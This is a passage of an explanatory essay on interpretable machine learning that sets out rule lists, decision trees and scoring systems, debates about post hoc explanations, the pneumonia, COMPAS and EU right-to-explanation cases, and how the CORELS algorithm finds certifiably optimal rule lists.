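# Interpretable models as a remedy for opaque classifiers, and what a rigorous science of interpretability would require

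## What is an opaque classifier, and what counts as an interpretable model?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and gives it one label from a fixed list. For example, it may label a loan application as grant or refuse, an email as spam or not spam, or a lung scan as tumour or no tumour. Banks, hospitals and courts use classifiers for decisions that people used to make alone. Many of these programs predict well but don't explain their decisions in a way a person could follow. Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to remedy this by building models people can read. Its standard example is a short list of if-then rules. Many papers in the field have not addressed whether people understand such a list better, or how to show that they do.

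Most classifiers are learned from data rather than written by hand, usually through supervised learning. A learning algorithm receives many past cases, each with its correct label, and produces a model, which is a procedure for labelling new cases. The algorithm works on measured properties of each case, called features, such as age, income or number of missed payments. Training accuracy is the share of the cases used for learning that the model labels correctly. A model could score perfectly on those cases by storing them, so researchers hold other cases back and report test accuracy, the share of the held-back cases that the model labels correctly. Test accuracy is often lower than training accuracy. For example, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, present a model for a small benchmark called Monk 2 with a training accuracy of 75.74% and a test accuracy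 of 69.44%.

A classifier is opaque if no person can follow its computation, or if its owner keeps the computation secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for the same two situations. Deep neural networks are opaque because they are complex. They pass an input through many layers of simple numerical units, and Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that even scientists who know every parameter cannot easily match the activity of the units to anything they recognise in the data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is opaque because its makers do not publish the formula. It uses more than 130 factors, but even a simple formula would be opaque if it were kept secret.

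Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does not make it less complex. Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises, adds technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, since an engineer may understand a model that the loan officer who has to use it does not. Burrell traces the opacity of complex models to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", so both kinds of opacity depend partly on who is trying to understand the model.

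### Models that a person can read

The smallest readable unit is a rule, which pairs a condition on the features with an outcome. Researchers combine rules in several ways, and an invented bank's loan model will serve to show them. The bank uses a rule list, which a reader takes from the top, stopping at the first line that applies:

1. If the applicant has two or more missed payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 30,000, grant.
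3. Otherwise, if savings are at least 10,000, grant.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, an income of 20,000 and savings of 15,000. Line 1 does not apply. Line 2 does not apply because the income is below 30,000. Line 3 applies, so the bank grants the loan and the reader does not reach line 4.

The word "otherwise" makes a line depend on the lines before it. Line 3 alone suggests that anyone with savings of 10,000 will get a loan, but an applicant with three missed payments and savings of 50,000 is refused. A rule set (many papers call it a decision set) removes this dependence, because its rules have no order and each one includes all of its own conditions. As a rule set, the bank's model grants a loan if the applicant has fewer than two missed payments and an income of at least 30,000. It also grants one if the applicant has fewer than two missed payments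 and savings of at least 10,000. It refuses everyone else. A reader can start with either rule, but the condition about missed payments has to appear in both.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the outcome. The bank's tree would have three questions and four leaves. The first question would be about missed payments, and the bank would refuse anyone with two or more. For everyone else, the tree would continue with income and then, if necessary, savings. Rudin and colleagues describe a rule list as a one-sided tree, and writing each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a rule turns the tree into a rule list.

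A weighted score instead gives points for features and compares the total with a threshold. The bank could award one point for an income of at least 30,000 and one for savings of at least 10,000, subtract two for two or more missed payments, and lend to anyone whose total is one or higher. The applicant above scores one. The list, the set, the tree and the score make the same decision for every possible applicant, so any difference in how easy they are to use must come from the reader.

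Doctors already work with scores like this. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 at 40, and subtracts 6 for women. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A woman of 65 with a body mass index of 32 and normal blood pressure scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, a negative result. If she develops hypertension, her total rises to 4 and the result turns positive. Small whole numbers make such what-if questions easy to answer, which would be much harder with weights like 53.2 and −61.8.

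A readable model still has to come out of the data somehow. Since the 1980s most tree-learning algorithms have been greedy: they pick the best-looking question at the top, then the best-looking one below it, and so on, and prune the result afterwards without going back to repair a bad early choice. The Monk 2 model with 69.44% test accuracy is a tree of this kind, with 16 leaves, from an algorithm called CART. A newer algorithm, GOSDT, instead looks for the tree that minimises

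error rate + C × (number of leaves),

where the user sets C, the amount of training accuracy worth giving up to save one leaf. At C = 0.01, an extra leaf earns its place only if it corrects at least one training case in a hundred. On Monk 2 GOSDT found a tree with nine leaves, a training accuracy of 81.07% and a test accuracy of 73.15%. The smaller tree was the better one, though a single benchmark says little about how often that happens.

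### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

The models in the last few paragraphs are all interpretable in the sense that their makers intend people to read them directly. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. Suppose the bank replaces its rule list with a neural network, which outputs "refuse" for the same applicant. The staff cannot read the network, but they can apply a separate method to explain its output.

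*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts these methods into several families. Some train another model to generate a verbal explanation, and others visualize what a network has learned. Local methods explain one case at a time. They might fit a small linear model to the network's outputs for applicants very similar to this one, and report that income carried the most weight. For images, a popular local method is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture where a change would most affect the output. Explanation by example would show the bank the past applicants that the network represents as most similar to this one.

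The rule list is both the decision procedure and the explanation of the decision. Rudin stresses that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, whereas an explanation of a black box is usually a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour and can disagree with it on the rest. Lipton is less inclined to dismiss post hoc explanations, and observes that they are the only kind people can give of themselves. A loan officer may decide by one process and explain the decision by a quite separate one.

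### Three senses of transparency

Lipton mainly objects that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and that the word covers several different ideas. Lipton prefers the word "transparency" for models that people read directly, and divides it into types according to what a person is supposed to understand.

Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through the whole model, calculation by calculation, to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, for instance, it is possible to prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for unseen data.

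The bank's four-line list is both simulatable and decomposable. A decision tree with about 5,000 nodes, roughly half of them questions and half leaves, is not simulatable as a whole, because nobody can hold it all in mind. But if the tree is evenly balanced, any one applicant meets only eleven or twelve questions between the top and a leaf, and a clerk with a pencil could trace that path in a minute or two. Lipton noticed this feature of trees and suggested that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction, in which case this tree is simulatable only in the second sense.

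It also passes the decomposability test, provided that every question is about something like income or savings. If the bank's engineers feed it rescaled combinations of account balances, it fails that test too. Even parts that look meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

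Decision trees only partly meet the standard of algorithmic transparency. A greedy tree-learner is easy to describe, but it offers nothing like the proof available for linear models, and Rudin and colleagues stress that its users cannot tell how far the resulting tree falls short of the best possible one. Later writers have also changed what the term means. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), algorithmic transparency is the ability to understand the procedure that leads to a model's output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies it to the path from input to output. The 5,000-node tree easily meets that definition, and any neural network with published weights arguably does too, since every multiplication can be inspected. Lipton's original sense is more useful because it separates understanding how a model learns from understanding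 how it produces an output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the way neural networks learn remains opaque even to people with full access to the learning mechanism.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. His 2015 post *The Myth of Model Interpretability* had already made this point about single trees that grow too large. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of ordinary decision trees in its experiments so that a person can still simulate them.

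### Competing definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This covers both rule lists and post hoc accounts. It leaves open what an explanation is, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". It also doesn't specify which human, although they expect a reader's expertise to affect which explanations work. It doesn't require the explanation to be true either, so a fluent but false sentence about why the bank's network refused a loan could still meet the definition.

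Another common definition comes from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts a version of it, defining interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". The word "cause" rules out fluent but false explanations, and "degree" allows one model to be more interpretable than another, though the definition gives no unit for comparing them. It also does not specify whether the observer must understand the model as a whole. The 5,000-node tree does well by this standard because an observer can read the dozen answers behind any one refusal, yet that observer may still have no idea of the bank's lending policy. "The cause" is also ambiguous, because a decision can have more than one. The applicant in the example got a loan because of savings of 15,000 and equally because of a clean payment record,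 and would have been refused without either one.

Beisbart and Räz quote the same survey in different words. In their version, a system is interpretable if a person can understand its operations, either by introspection or through an explanation. This definition concerns the whole system rather than a single decision, and the big tree is much less interpretable by it. They object that any definition of interpretability in terms of explanation or understanding is of little help until it is clear what those are.

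Writers also disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing. Miller treats the two as synonyms but distinguishes both from justification, which shows that a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. For example, the bank might justify line 3 by pointing out that people with savings tend to repay, although the model doesn't contain that fact. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements, and *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) also argues that there are good reasons to separate them.

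Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, and calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints that suit its field. A hospital may want a model with few features, or one in which predicted risk never falls as age rises. Limiting the number of features would be pointless for photographs, because a classifier that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand. This is sensible advice for somebody building a model, but it leaves the builder to judge whether the constraints have helped anyone understand the model. Lipton asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to choose a specific definition and then show that the model meets it. None of the definitions above comes with a procedure for showing that, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their paper largely to propose such procedures.

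## Why understand a classifier that already predicts well?

Measuring how well people understand a classifier is worthwhile only if that understanding is useful. If a model already predicts well on held-out cases, one can fairly ask what more anyone needs. A well-known answer is the pneumonia story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, since home treatment is cheaper and safer for low-risk patients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and uses a fixed formula to convert the total into a probability. AUC ("area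 under the curve") is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its output, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

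The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change to zero or a positive number.

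The researchers inferred the asthma pattern from a different model trained on the same kind of data; nobody found it inside a network. No patient came to harm. Caruana worked on the original project, so the 2015 paper is also a participant's account, written two decades later.

### What the later model brought to light

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets. It held 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and described each with 46 features. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model was a generalised additive model, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution to the risk:

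log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last feature) + terms for 10 pairs of features.

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets contributions be added up. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, roughly the average in this dataset. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that total to at least −1.2, or a risk of about 23%. Each f here can take any shape, whereas logistic regression requires a straight line, and a doctor reads it as a graph.

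The additive model reached an AUC of 0.858. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many simpler models reached 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

The graph for asthma showed the old pattern of lower risk. A user can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and leave the other 55 terms alone. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more extensive care, and wanted someone to investigate before anyone used the model. According to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications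 Such As Health Care*, the 1990s project had missed the chest pain pattern because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. The researchers had therefore been right to worry about unseen patterns, but the omission also means that reading one model is an unreliable way to find out what another contains.

Reading the additive model also has limits. The graph for asthma shows that the model lowers the risk, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can explain why. Where nobody has such knowledge, a graph may remain unexplained. The risk curve for age jumps at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether doctors treat people over 85 differently or the jump is an artefact. A model can also have too many terms to check. The same paper presents a second additive model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms, but discusses only the six largest for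 each of three patients. A mistake like the asthma one could easily be among the terms that nobody looked at.

### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a general argument that explains why good test results were not enough here. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People want more from a classifier than accuracy. They may also want it to be safe, for example, or free of discrimination.
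2. They cannot write some of these wants down in full. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every confounding factor that could make a credit score discriminatory.
3. A learning algorithm optimises only what its objective contains, and a test checks only what its designers thought of. Neither covers the rest.
4. If a person can follow the system's reasoning, that person can judge the reasoning against the wants that nobody wrote down.

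They call the gap in step 2 incompleteness, and hold that the need for interpretability comes from it. In the pneumonia project, the written objective was to predict deaths. From its data a model could estimate

P(death | the patient's features, the usual care for such patients),

whereas the decision about admission depended on

P(death | the patient's features, treatment at home).

Asthmatic patients face a much lower risk with the usual care than without it. Testing the model on held-back patients could not reveal this difference, because they had also received the usual care. Deleting the asthma term would probably worsen the test score slightly, even though it would make the model safer to use.

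An insurer, however, might want the first probability. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. Step 4 therefore requires slightly more than it seems to, because a reader who understands every term of the model must also know what the model is for to see the asthma term as a mistake.

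Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. When engineers combine several sensor readings to locate a missile, their estimate is uncertain, but they can calculate how uncertain it is. Statisticians can likewise calculate the typical size of the errors that a small dataset produces. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has measured, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Another 100,000 patients from the same hospitals would have made the estimate of the asthma effect more precise, but its direction would still have been wrong for the decision at hand.

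They expect incompleteness in five kinds of situation. The pneumonia case is an example of what they call mismatched objectives, where the algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Their own example is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Safety is another, because a complex system has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Ethics is a third, because fairness may be too abstract to encode and because people think of some biases only after the fact. Developers of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, did not intend to build in gender stereotypes and discovered them later.

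Scientific understanding is a rather different case, because a scientist may be satisfied with the model's predictions and still want to learn something from how it makes them. Since nobody can fully specify what counts as knowledge, the scientist has to ask for an explanation. The argument looks weakest for the remaining situation, trade-offs between goals such as privacy and accuracy. Each goal may have an exact definition, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Reading a rule list does not settle that. A chart of the accuracy available at each level of privacy would probably help more.

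Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe two cases in which explanation is unnecessary. In the first, the system's mistakes have no significant consequences. In the second, the problem is so well studied, and the system so thoroughly validated in real use, that people trust its results despite occasional errors. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The pneumonia networks had good test scores but no record in real use, so they would not have qualified. The first exemption can be hard to apply because somebody must already know that the mistakes are harmless. For example, an ad server could show well-paid jobs mostly to men without any single advertisement looking like a serious error.

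The philosopher London would extend the exemption for validated systems to much of medicine, an argument Buijsman (2023) reviews in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they were justified by evidence that it did work, ideally from randomised trials. London thinks people should judge algorithms the same way. Buijsman answers that a doctor can still give reasons for choosing aspirin for a particular patient, and that a diagnostic algorithm's role is more like the doctor's than the drug's. That seems right, but it does not refute London's point about trials. A trial in which hospitals followed the networks' advice might well have exposed the asthma problem without anyone inspecting a model, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and observing that they got worse.

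### Can people pursue the underlying aims directly?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a general black box problem to solve. Krishnan argues, as Lipton had, that the word "interpretability" is unclear, and adds that the causes of an output are not the same as a justification for it. Someone who explains an answer by describing their neurons firing has given a cause but not a reason, a comparison that Krishnan applies to neural networks, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper. The comparison has less force against short rule models, where "asthma, therefore lower risk" is both the step that produces the output and a claim that a doctor can dispute.

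The more serious objection is that interpretability is only a means to other aims. Krishnan argues that people can pursue each of these aims in other ways. Buijsman replies to Krishnan on each aim.

Krishnan addresses the aim of justified trust by pointing to reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. On this view, a classifier with a good record justifies belief in its outputs, even if nobody understands it. Buijsman objects that a good average record is weak evidence about an individual case, particularly an unusual one. Krishnan could respond that software can detect unusual cases. But such software cannot tell which of them the classifier handles sensibly and which it gets badly wrong.

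Krishnan is more persuasive on discrimination. People can compare outcomes between groups, run the classifier on synthetic cases and examine the training data without understanding how it computes its predictions. Buijsman largely accepts this, but adds that these checks aren't guaranteed to find every problem.

Krishnan also considers how to weigh a classifier against a human expert. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the classifier relies on, which people can find out by testing it. Buijsman replies that two parties can use the same features and still reach opposite conclusions. The pneumonia case illustrates this, since the doctors and the models both considered asthma but drew opposite conclusions from it.

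Still, that case supports interpretability less strongly than its advocates might like, because Krishnan's approach could have found the asthma problem in a neural network. Without knowing how the network worked inside, the researchers could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 features, a program could do the same for every feature and for all 1,035 pairs of features. Someone with medical knowledge would then have to review the results. The objection and the argument from incompleteness come closest to agreeing here. Someone has to compare the classifier's behaviour with knowledge that nobody wrote into the tests, but that person doesn't always need to examine how the classifier works.

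The remaining reason to understand a classifier is that direct methods require an aim that somebody has already stated. To measure fairness, someone must first choose the groups and the metric. Once the researchers knew about the asthma problem, they could have written a test for it and applied it to any model, readable or not, but before that they had no reason to write one. Inspecting the rules themselves, or a full set of what-if results, is a way to find out which tests are missing.

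This also answers a dilemma from Robbins, another philosopher in Buijsman's review. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could program those considerations directly instead of using machine learning. But people often recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to prohibit. Buijsman makes the same point about driving, which most people can judge but almost nobody can reduce to rules. Recognition has limits, though, since the jump in risk at 86 was not obviously absurd in the way the asthma rule was.

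Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, agree with Krishnan that researchers should name their actual ends, but note that an end can be testable even if an algorithm cannot optimise it. They compare interpretability methods to an X-ray, which shows a fracture but not how healthy the patient is. One of their examples is an image classifier that may detect tennis rackets by looking for a person nearby. Whether it does so is a narrow enough question for a method to pass or fail on. They also want researchers to show first that simpler checks are not enough, which is a fair concession to Krishnan.

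Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and allows that it may matter in science and for public acceptance. *The Allure of Simplicity*, by Grote, likewise treats opacity in medical models as a problem only when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original setting, or harder for clinicians to decide well with its help. Buijsman says it is partly an empirical question whether people who understand a classifier catch more of its mistakes. The pneumonia case is a striking example, but a single case cannot settle that question.

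### The right to an explanation in European law

Doshi-Velez and Kim also had a legal reason for urgency, because they expected European Union rules to create a "right to explanation" by 2018. Those rules, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. But the GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in its preamble, which left doubt about whether the right existed.

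The Court of Justice of the European Union removed most of that doubt on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good. The Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, so that she could contest the decision.

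The Court ruled that a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data. A company may therefore keep an opaque classifier if it can give a true and understandable account of what the classifier did. According to the Court of Justice's press release, a company that believes the account would reveal trade secrets must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

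Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Someone whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

The start date of Article 86 is unclear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed many duties for these high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. In the original proposal, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the delay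 covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept its August 2026 date. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much anyone can demand under Article 86 before December 2027. Until then, someone refused credit by an algorithm has a firmer claim under the GDPR. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

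## Why not explain the opaque model afterwards, and what does a readable model cost in accuracy?

Rudin doubts that companies can reliably give a true account of what an opaque classifier did, and argues that for high-stakes decisions they should build a readable model instead. She points out that a post hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original in every case, the owner could discard the original. So if the owner still needs the original, the imitation must differ from it in some cases.

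Suppose the bank's engineers fit a short rule list to the outputs of the bank's neural network, and the list agrees with the network on 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, the list reaches a different decision from the network, so its explanation is wrong. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or the network.

That conclusion seems too strong. The bank can run both models on any applicant, and when they give different answers, the staff know the explanation has failed for that person. Rudin's further point, that two models can agree on the output for different reasons, is harder to answer. The list might refuse people for low income while the network refuses them for missed payments. If most applicants with missed payments also have low incomes, the two will nearly always agree, and the explanation will nearly always be false. Comparing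 outputs on past applicants would not reveal this. Changing one feature at a time might, but then the staff would be testing the network directly and would have little use for the list.

Other explanations contain too little information to be right or wrong. A saliency map shows which part of a picture affected the output, but not how. Rudin reproduces two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Rudin would prefer researchers to call many of these outputs "summaries of predictions", which implies less than "explanation".

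### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret formula that US courts use to predict rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. As part of its case, ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, and in that model race still made a difference after allowing for age and criminal history.

Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If its scores depend nonlinearly on age, a linear imitation will be off by different amounts at different ages. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a race term can absorb some of that error even if COMPAS does not use race. ProPublica's model could therefore imitate the scores well and still be wrong about which features produced them, though Rudin does not show that COMPAS is fair.

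Rudin also objects that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must somehow account for it themselves, and some may not know that. She also complains that its 130 or more factors invite typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. Her lecture slides mention Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

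Against COMPAS, Rudin sets this rule list, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

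*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CORELS, reports that such lists are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. It also reports the same accuracy as random forests, an opaque method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Rudin adds that the list and COMPAS make similar kinds of mistakes, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

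Matching COMPAS's accuracy does not make the list a good basis for sentencing. It predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. But a defence lawyer can see that and object in court without hiring a statistician. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models make predictions without describing causes, and do not account for the difference between jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous.

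COMPAS is also an awkward example for an argument against complex models. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The case therefore supports publication at least as strongly as it supports rule lists. Rudin attributes the secrecy to commercial incentives, since a company can't charge a licence fee for three simple rules. Rudin proposes, among other remedies, forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods did on the same task.

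### What can be said for post hoc methods?

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that many practitioners would rather explain an accurate black box afterwards than give up any accuracy. One argument for this is that any explanation has to leave things out if its audience is to follow it. The explainer must simplify enough for the audience but keep the model's essential features, a problem that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, calls the approximation dilemma. On this view, an imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time may be a good explanation for one purpose and a bad one for another.

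The argument that explanations must be wrong also does not apply to some post hoc methods, because they do not imitate the model. Rudin gives the example of a counterfactual explanation that tells a customer the bank would have granted her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. The bank can check this statement by running the network again with the smaller debt, and if the output changes, the statement is exactly true. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and that the method leaves out circumstances missing from the database. These are fair objections to the statement's usefulness, but they do not make it false.

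Rudin grants that post hoc methods can help find faults. A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin thinks either an interpretable model or a black box with an explanation would have exposed this.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) propose a readable model as an alternative to post hoc methods in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, but their experiments also provide evidence in favour of post hoc methods. They made four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined each case's label, then tested how well each method identified those features. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 for a perfect selection and falls with every feature missed or wrongly included. LIME, a post hoc method that fits a small linear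 model around a single case, averaged 0.71 across the four tasks when they applied it to an accurate opaque model. Their own readable model averaged 0.54, and an additive model averaged 0.46.

Eisenberg and colleagues list the post hoc scores for reference only, because they play no part in any prediction. The experiment also measures which features matter in the data, and the opaque model may use different ones. A biologist looking for risk genes wants to know about the data, so LIME on an accurate model could serve her better than a less accurate readable model. But a loan applicant contesting a refusal needs to know what the bank's model used.

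### How does a program find a short rule list?

A readable model has to predict well to compete with any of this. Unlike the greedy algorithms, CORELS (the name comes from "certifiably optimal rule lists") can prove that its result is the best of its kind. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

This has the same form as GOSDT's objective for trees, with rules in place of leaves. The final "otherwise" line does not count as a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. On 1,000 past loan applicants, it would have to reduce the number of mistakes by at least eleven, because a reduction of ten would leave the objective unchanged.

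CORELS takes candidate conditions that another program has collected from the data, such as "aged 21 to 23 and two or three prior offences", and arranges them in order. In each arrangement, a condition predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases that reach and satisfy it. The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements, since 300 candidate conditions allow more than two trillion ordered lists of five rules.

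CORELS avoids most of that work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and calls the unfinished list a prefix. Later rules can never reach the cases that a prefix has already labelled, so its mistakes on them are permanent. This gives a lower bound, which is a value that no completed version of the list can beat:

mistakes already made ÷ number of training cases + λ × rules already used.

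Suppose the search over 1,000 applicants has found a three-rule list with 120 mistakes. Its value is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The program then reaches a two-rule prefix that has already mislabelled 140 applicants. The prefix's lower bound is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16, which already exceeds 0.15 and can only rise as the list grows. The program therefore discards the prefix and every list that starts with it, including more than 26 million five-rule lists, without evaluating any of those lists.

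Two other kinds of bound save more work. A rule that applies to fewer than ten of the 1,000 applicants cannot correct enough mistakes to offset its penalty of 0.01, so no best list contains one. Two prefixes with the same conditions in a different order label the same applicants and leave the same ones for the rules below, so only the order with fewer mistakes is worth continuing. Three conditions have six possible orders, so the program can drop five of them. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this second bound.

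The program stops when it has examined or ruled out every list. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, a 2023 paper that reuses CORELS, notes that the order in which CORELS explores prefixes affects its speed but not the final value, given enough time and memory. "Certifiably optimal" means that the completed search proves no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower value on the training data.

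CORELS proves that its list is the best only for the training data, the chosen λ and the available conditions. Another list might do better on new cases, and a tree or a weighted score might do better than any list. The proof is still useful when the result is disappointing. If a greedy algorithm produces a poor list, its user cannot tell whether the search failed or no good list exists. A CORELS user knows that the search did not fail, and can try better features or another kind of model.

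On public datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, Angelino and colleagues usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. Accuracy on held-back cases was similar to or better than that of the greedy tree-learners CART and C4.5. The Broward list took less than a minute. With many more features, the program may have to stop early, as *Fairwashing* (2019) explains, and return a list without the proof.

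### Why would a simple model predict as well as a complex one?

An algorithm like CORELS can find a good short list only if one exists. Rudin expects one to exist in many fields because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name for the common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

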